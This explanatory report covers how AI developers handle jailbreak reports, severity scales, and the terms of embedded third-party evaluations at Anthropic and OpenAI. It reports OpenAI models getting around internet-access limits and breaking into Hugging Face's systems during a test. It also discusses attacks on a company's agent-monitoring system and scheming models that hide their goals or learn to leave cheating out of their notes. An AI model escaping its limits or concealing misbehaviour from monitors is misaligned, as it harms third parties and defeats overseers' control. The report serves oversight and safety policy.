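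The judges' system recorded every prompt and reply, so nobody could hide failed attempts. Most developers lack this advantage when they receive outside reports. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. Judging other reports required a lawyer, or someone who could tell whether a chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues concluded that a developer unable to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

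While working through the reports, the judges also discovered that the organisers had mistakenly connected OLMo's safety filter in a way that made jailbreaks easier than expected. A developer that dismissed similar reports as repetitive might have missed this.

Participants at DEF CON could argue their case to the judges in person, but elsewhere the two sides may never discuss the evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic disputed a public claim that someone had jailbroken Fable 5. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, neither side in such disputes tends to offer much evidence that others can reproduce, so the more respected institution usually wins. Software has a public system for tracking reported flaws, CVE, but AI jailbreaks have no established equivalent.

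The most consequential dispute concerned the Amazon report that preceded the government's order. Anthropic said at the time that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings. It gave the report to Moussouris for her opinion, and she said the company wasn't paying her. In an account from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she said the report showed experts using Fable to find and patch bugs, which she called "the model working as intended". Her experience gives her opinion weight, although Anthropic chose whom to ask.

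Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders add up scores on the four criteria that Anthropic proposed when it restored Fable. The total sets a minimum grade, which graders can raise. If a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, graders skip the other criteria and give it a 0.

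Anthropic illustrates this last rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have scored highly. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, and Google's (2023) bounties similarly excluded harmful answers already available online. But if two companies have equally weak safeguards, each can cite the other's model as a reason to give jailbreaks of its own model a low score.

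The scale gives a technique 0 for how easy it is to obtain if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is posted online. That is correct as a measure of urgency, because the company has more time when a technique is secret. But developers shouldn't use the same number to set rewards, because it doesn't measure how good the finding was and would penalise testers for behaving responsibly.

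### How developers have responded

Feffer and colleagues did the earliest survey of developers' responses in 2024. They reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks and found that developers' public reactions were "muted and generally mixed". Some researchers had told OpenAI and Anthropic about flaws in their models, but the flaws mostly remained.

Feffer and colleagues describe one exception, in which researchers got ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI then made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. The order of events suggests that publication prompted the fix, though OpenAI may simply have needed the time. Under the new terms, anyone who tested whether the fix worked would also be breaking the rules.

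At DEF CON, the institute acted within two days, mainly by changing its documentation. A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the institute added a statement that the model wasn't meant for this use. That should protect users who read the documentation, but others can still get legal advice from the model. The institute expected to use the jailbreak reports to improve later versions.

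Companies publish few figures about what happens to reports. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) states that the company received nearly 10,000 reports across all its products and paid for nearly 600, or about 6%. OpenAI's security programme has rewarded 409 issues since April 2023, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty to catch AI abuse*. SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025.

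None of these figures shows how many jailbreak reports a company fixed, disputed or ignored. A low share of rewarded reports isn't evidence of neglect, because bounty programmes attract many weak and duplicate submissions. It would be more useful to know how many jailbreaks the company confirmed, how severe they were and how long each took to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish these figures for every model.

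Developers can respond quickly when the report comes from someone important. Anthropic had a new filter against Amazon's technique within three weeks of the government's order. It was also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day, and it promised to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class.

OpenAI also acted on reports from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests before GPT-5.6 launched. According to OpenAI's system card, as cited in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the company reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. The testers had developed some of them in only hours, so fixing them gave little assurance that no others remained. Unlike Barton-Cooper with xAI, the institute learned that OpenAI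 had received and reproduced its findings.

### Why a company might prefer not to answer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of being sued may discourage companies from replying to flaw reports. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if the company's own records show that it knew about a danger and did nothing. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this could deter developers from documenting risks at all. A detailed reply to a jailbreak report would confirm that someone at the company had read it, and a severity grade would show how seriously the company took it.

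Ignoring a report gives a developer little legal protection, because the sender still has a copy and an automated reply shows that it arrived. A court might also regard ignoring a detailed warning as careless in itself. Fear of liability therefore explains vague replies and a reluctance to discuss severity in writing better than it explains silence, which could equally result from an understaffed safety team.

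The critics' evidence that developers worry about liability is SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 but backed away from it after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start. OpenAI's testimony suggests that liability matters to the company, but it still accepts and pays for reports of biology jailbreaks. No public evidence connects xAI's silence to a fear of lawsuits.

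### What the remedies would cost

Publishing the criteria for a severe jailbreak would be one of the easier reforms. Anthropic has already published draft criteria for hacking. Biology is harder, because a detailed rubric could reveal which information matters most to someone making a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for enough detail to let an expert judge whether a finding qualifies. They would also let testers appeal to an independent specialist. A company could overrule the specialist only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count such cases in its published statistics. The main burden would be on specialists' time, and even 200 reports were a heavy load at DEF CON.

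Narrower NDAs would take very little effort to write. Testers would keep the full prompts and the harmful answers secret, but they could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. The developer would give up some control over its reputation. There is also a safety risk, because attackers can learn from even a general description which approach is worth trying, and a fixed period may end before the repair is ready.

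Outsiders also need some protection from the companies whose models they test. Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so a tester who reports a jailbreak is admitting to a violation. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into its infrastructure, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that such promises may not cover jailbreaks. McGregor and colleagues want policies that protect independent testers even where a company has no reporting programme.

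A criminal caught asking for weapon recipes could claim to be a tester. Registering testers would help tell the two apart, and Anthropic already requires people in its bounty programmes to use specially marked accounts. But registration excludes people who find a flaw by accident, and a company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. A law could protect more people, although lawmakers would have to define good faith clearly enough for a court to recognise it.

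The most ambitious proposal is a shared clearing house. Someone who found a jailbreak would submit it once. Independent staff would check who had sent it, grade it on a common scale, and alert every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the flaw, after which the finder could publish a safe account of it and collect a reward funded jointly by the developers. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws in roughly this way since 1988.

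An independent body that received and graded outsiders' reports would solve several problems at once, but it would need permanent staff, outside specialists and money for rewards. If developers pay for it, they may gain influence over the grades. Its large collection of working jailbreaks would also tempt thieves. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement under which its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can share such information. Using that agreement more would be cheaper, but it wouldn't give outsiders a place to send reports or an independent judge of them.

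Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI in July 2026, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's existing process. It is at an early stage and depends on developers being willing to respond. With software, CERT/CC can put pressure on a slow company by publishing the flaw after a deadline. It couldn't safely publish a working jailbreak for chemical weapons, but it could announce that a company had received a serious report and not answered it.

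## Who controls what testers can see and say

Testing a model before its release requires the developer's permission. The developer chooses the testers, decides what they can see and sets how long they have, which is sometimes only days. It may also pay them and review their reports before publication. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that outside testers have to stay on developers' "good side". A developer doesn't have to invite testers back, and anyone it doesn't invite has to wait for the public release.

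### What testers depend on

Nathan Labenz lost his access to GPT-4 after OpenAI learned that he was talking to people outside the company. He had a business to return to, but an organisation that exists to evaluate leading models has more to lose, because only a few companies make them. Even if the developer makes no threats, the hope of testing the next model gives an evaluator a reason to call a result "notable" when "serious" would be just as fair. Readers would never know, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

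Evaluators sometimes publish conclusions that a developer won't like. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access a few months later, but a less well-known evaluator might worry that a bad review would end its access.

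Financial dependence on developers is the easiest kind for testers to remove. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units used to measure model use. Other evaluators charge fees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Accenture can supply far more staff than a nonprofit, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a financial interest in customers trusting the models.

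Personal ties between testers and developers are harder to remove than fees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, as Gyges says, but disclosure doesn't remove them. A strict ban on such ties would exclude many qualified testers, because the people who know how to test these models mostly learned it alongside the people who build them.

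Testers also depend on the developer for information, and they can't ask for a document they don't know exists. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers give evaluators any information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers explain each refusal. This would at least leave a record of what the evaluator didn't see.

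The developer often has a say in what the public learns, too. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic chose to print that advice in its system card. In September 2026, OpenAI set out its expectations for outside assessors. Developers would get time to fix a problem before the assessor published it, and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Time for repairs is a normal part of coordinated disclosure, and redactions can keep a company's training methods from its competitors.

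A reader who sees a blacked-out passage can't tell whether it hid a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. The evaluator can help by stating whether the missing material matters. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement places almost no burden on the companies, but the evaluator's contract must allow it.

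### The government report that never came out

Governments can keep findings quiet as well. In October 2024 about 40 researchers took part in a red-teaming exercise organised through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Over two days they found 139 ways to make AI systems misbehave. Wired revealed in 2025 that NIST never published the report on the exercise. The magazine's anonymous sources said the agency had held back this and several other AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

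The report was more valuable for its lessons about method than for the number of its findings. The researchers used NIST's own guidance on AI risks to organise their attacks and found some of its categories too vague to apply. Companies using the same guidance could have learned from the report which parts to avoid. Without it, other red teams had to discover the problems themselves.

The systems' developers may have received the findings privately and fixed the flaws. But the researchers had done the work with public support, and the public got no benefit from it for many months, though no developer had to object for that to happen. Whoever commissions a test usually controls the report, so moving testing from companies to government changes who can suppress a finding but doesn't ensure that anyone publishes it.

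### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them, which is one reason a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI attracted so much attention in autumn 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

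A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They say they acted within the working norms of the time. If conduct that was normal last month can now get someone dismissed, they write, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. They deny leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

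Each also gave a separate explanation, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she had asked it to once she no longer needed the access. Balesni believed that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

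OpenAI rejects this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said its investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. The company added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

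OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. An employer can have legal and personal reasons for keeping such details private, but outsiders can't check its account without them. The researchers' version is also incomplete. Korbak's reason was given only in conversation, and people who lose their jobs seldom know everything the company considered. It isn't public whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct from others. Both sides may be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly when it is annoyed.

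The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the work continued, but it is impossible to say whether evaluators have less access than they would have had otherwise. The effect on other employees may matter more. Wang thought colleagues would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. If they do, evaluators who are allowed into the building could still learn little from the staff.

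### Why evaluators want to see a model in training

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This happened during development, when no outsider was watching. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it, because a model may have been running inside the company for months before it reaches that stage.

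METR had similarly argued in early 2025 that a model can be dangerous before it is released. The two organisations also point out that much of the risk lies in the company's procedures. A tester who gets a finished model through an ordinary interface can't see whether the developer monitors all of its internal agents, or whether anyone reads the alarms. METR tried a closer look in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Tests of the model alone would not have reached this safeguard.

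Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should also examine how a developer trains a model. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues goals of its own and hides this from its developers. Such a model could pass every test if it misbehaved only when it was unlikely to get caught and nobody could follow its reasoning. A version saved earlier in training might hide its goals less skillfully or reason more openly, but later training could remove those signs and leave the goals in place. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but considers it likely enough to justify checking. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a model develop this kind of scheming in real use.

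Apollo proposes starting with tests on several checkpoints from the same training run. With more access, evaluators could inspect the training data, the tasks for which the model earned rewards, and a log of what engineers did each time they noticed something wrong. Suppose a model's working notes mention cheating, and the mentions disappear after engineers train it on examples with cleaner notes. After one such correction the model may have stopped cheating, but after twenty it may just have learned to leave cheating out of its notes. The finished model's notes would look clean in both cases, but the log would show how often engineers had intervened.

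Developers can object that their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Apollo Research replies that some of this material, such as training data, is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping it on its own computers. An idea that fits into a sentence is harder to protect, because an evaluator who has heard it can't forget it. For such ideas, Apollo relies on NDAs and suggests starting with old training runs whose secrets have lost much of their value. Developers also hesitate to give access to outsiders who haven't learned to do this work, but outsiders can't learn it without access.

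Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. But it doubts that they would save developers much money, since a company's own engineers are better at finding the faults that make a model less useful. Its best practical argument is that evaluators can examine a training run while it is under way, and so can avoid delaying the launch, which is the main drawback of a longer test at the end.

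### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have since begun carrying out these commitments, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work inside the company. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, and it wants someone independent to examine that evidence and report what it shows. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, and has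 held early talks with Hugging Face.

METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and desks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from its publications, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

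On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside them. Apollo and Transluce have each described their conditions in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
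|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and length** | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| **What they see** | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, checkpoints and training data, monitoring systems, and approved employees | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests of alignment |
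| **Who may redact** | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information |
| **Unfavourable findings** | METR can publish them, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can publish them, and OpenAI may not seek a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce can publish them for released models, but not for internal-only ones |

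METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement is more like contract work than independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

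OpenAI will let Transluce examine at least one internal-only model, which the public can't use. Such models are the ones that worry many of the companies' own employees. But if Transluce found that the model deceived people, the rule about internal-only models would prevent it from publishing the result. If OpenAI never released the model, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, the public might never learn of the result. The full findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the committee as independent.

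Apollo can't freely publish what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from records. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its staff know. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

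The assessors at OpenAI seem to have bargained hard for the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Disputes over access or redactions go first to OpenAI's staff, then to its executives and the board committee. OpenAI or its parent organisation therefore hears every appeal, although formally the company may only "request" a redaction.

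### How far the access falls short

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, has made the same complaint about OpenAI's programme as a whole. She told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews are important because employees "help you find your blind spots".

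In Apollo's pilot, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may be an ordinary precaution against leaks, but it prevents employees from raising concerns with the assessors in private. An engineer who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about confidential information is unlikely to approach the assessors under that rule.

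OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects relationships with assessors to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a way to get OpenAI to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the details aren't settled.

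Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, and he thinks the chosen assessors are good. He also finds it plausible that OpenAI is keeping its promises to the White House. But OpenAI is not meeting the pledge Altman made on 12 September, and its announcement didn't mention that pledge. This criticism of the present terms is fair, but a company with little experience hosting outside evaluators has some reason to begin with short pilots and a limited list of models. The follow-up will be a better test of whether Altman meant what he said.

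Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to its own pledge, but it also depends on the company's consent. Gyges points out that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has there. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike METR's staff, those supervisors have legal backing, so a bank that dislikes their conclusions can't ask them to leave.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that even excellent access doesn't guarantee a reliable result, and asks how to ensure useful results now that companies have promised access. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were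 often unreliable, as Charnock and colleagues note. An outsider who reads only that investigators worked inside the company might assume that they saw everything and checked it all themselves.

When METR began working inside Anthropic, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Embedded assessments are difficult to repeat because the next team would need the same permission. Evaluators can partly solve this by stating exactly what they tested, how often and on which version, so that another team could at least try the same tests at a different company. Transluce will document its working conditions using a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make its access easier to compare with that of other evaluators.

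### Whether anyone has to act on the findings

Neither the terms that Transluce published for its work with OpenAI nor the reported terms for Apollo at OpenAI and METR at Anthropic oblige the developer to act on what the evaluator finds. OpenAI's principles give a developer time to fix problems before publication, but the developer could let that time pass without changing anything. The evaluator can then only publish its findings and explain what it wasn't allowed to publish.

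Publishing findings can be enough to prompt a response. After METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic prepared changes to the document, and METR (2026) expected the public version to resemble them. In November, a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research had a wider effect, leading some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR. But rewriting a report takes a company little effort. A finding that called for a months-long delay or for retraining an expensive model would be a much harder test of an evaluator's influence, and no embedded evaluator has publicly faced such a test yet.

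Charnock and colleagues want developers to name a senior employee who is formally responsible for responding to evaluators' findings. The company would publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, then report on its progress. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board, and eventually to a government body if the board did nothing. The evaluators would also publish detailed reports at least every quarter, listing the recommendations still outstanding. A developer could still reject every recommendation, but only publicly. When OpenAI removed Labenz from its red team in 2022, he had only a board member's assurance that the matter was being handled.

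Some people would go further and let evaluators stop a launch or a training run. Apollo could then have enforced its advice on Claude Opus 4. But a few private organisations would have power over products that many people want, and evaluators can be wrong. They might also call for delays too readily, since delays don't hurt them. If anyone is to have that power, a government has a better claim to it, because courts and voters can hold governments to account. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline shows that officials can use such power quickly, but may do so before anyone has weighed the evidence.

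The EU's code of practice requires signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois audit checks whether a company complies with the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. A company could therefore pass the audit without answering an embedded evaluator's most worrying finding.
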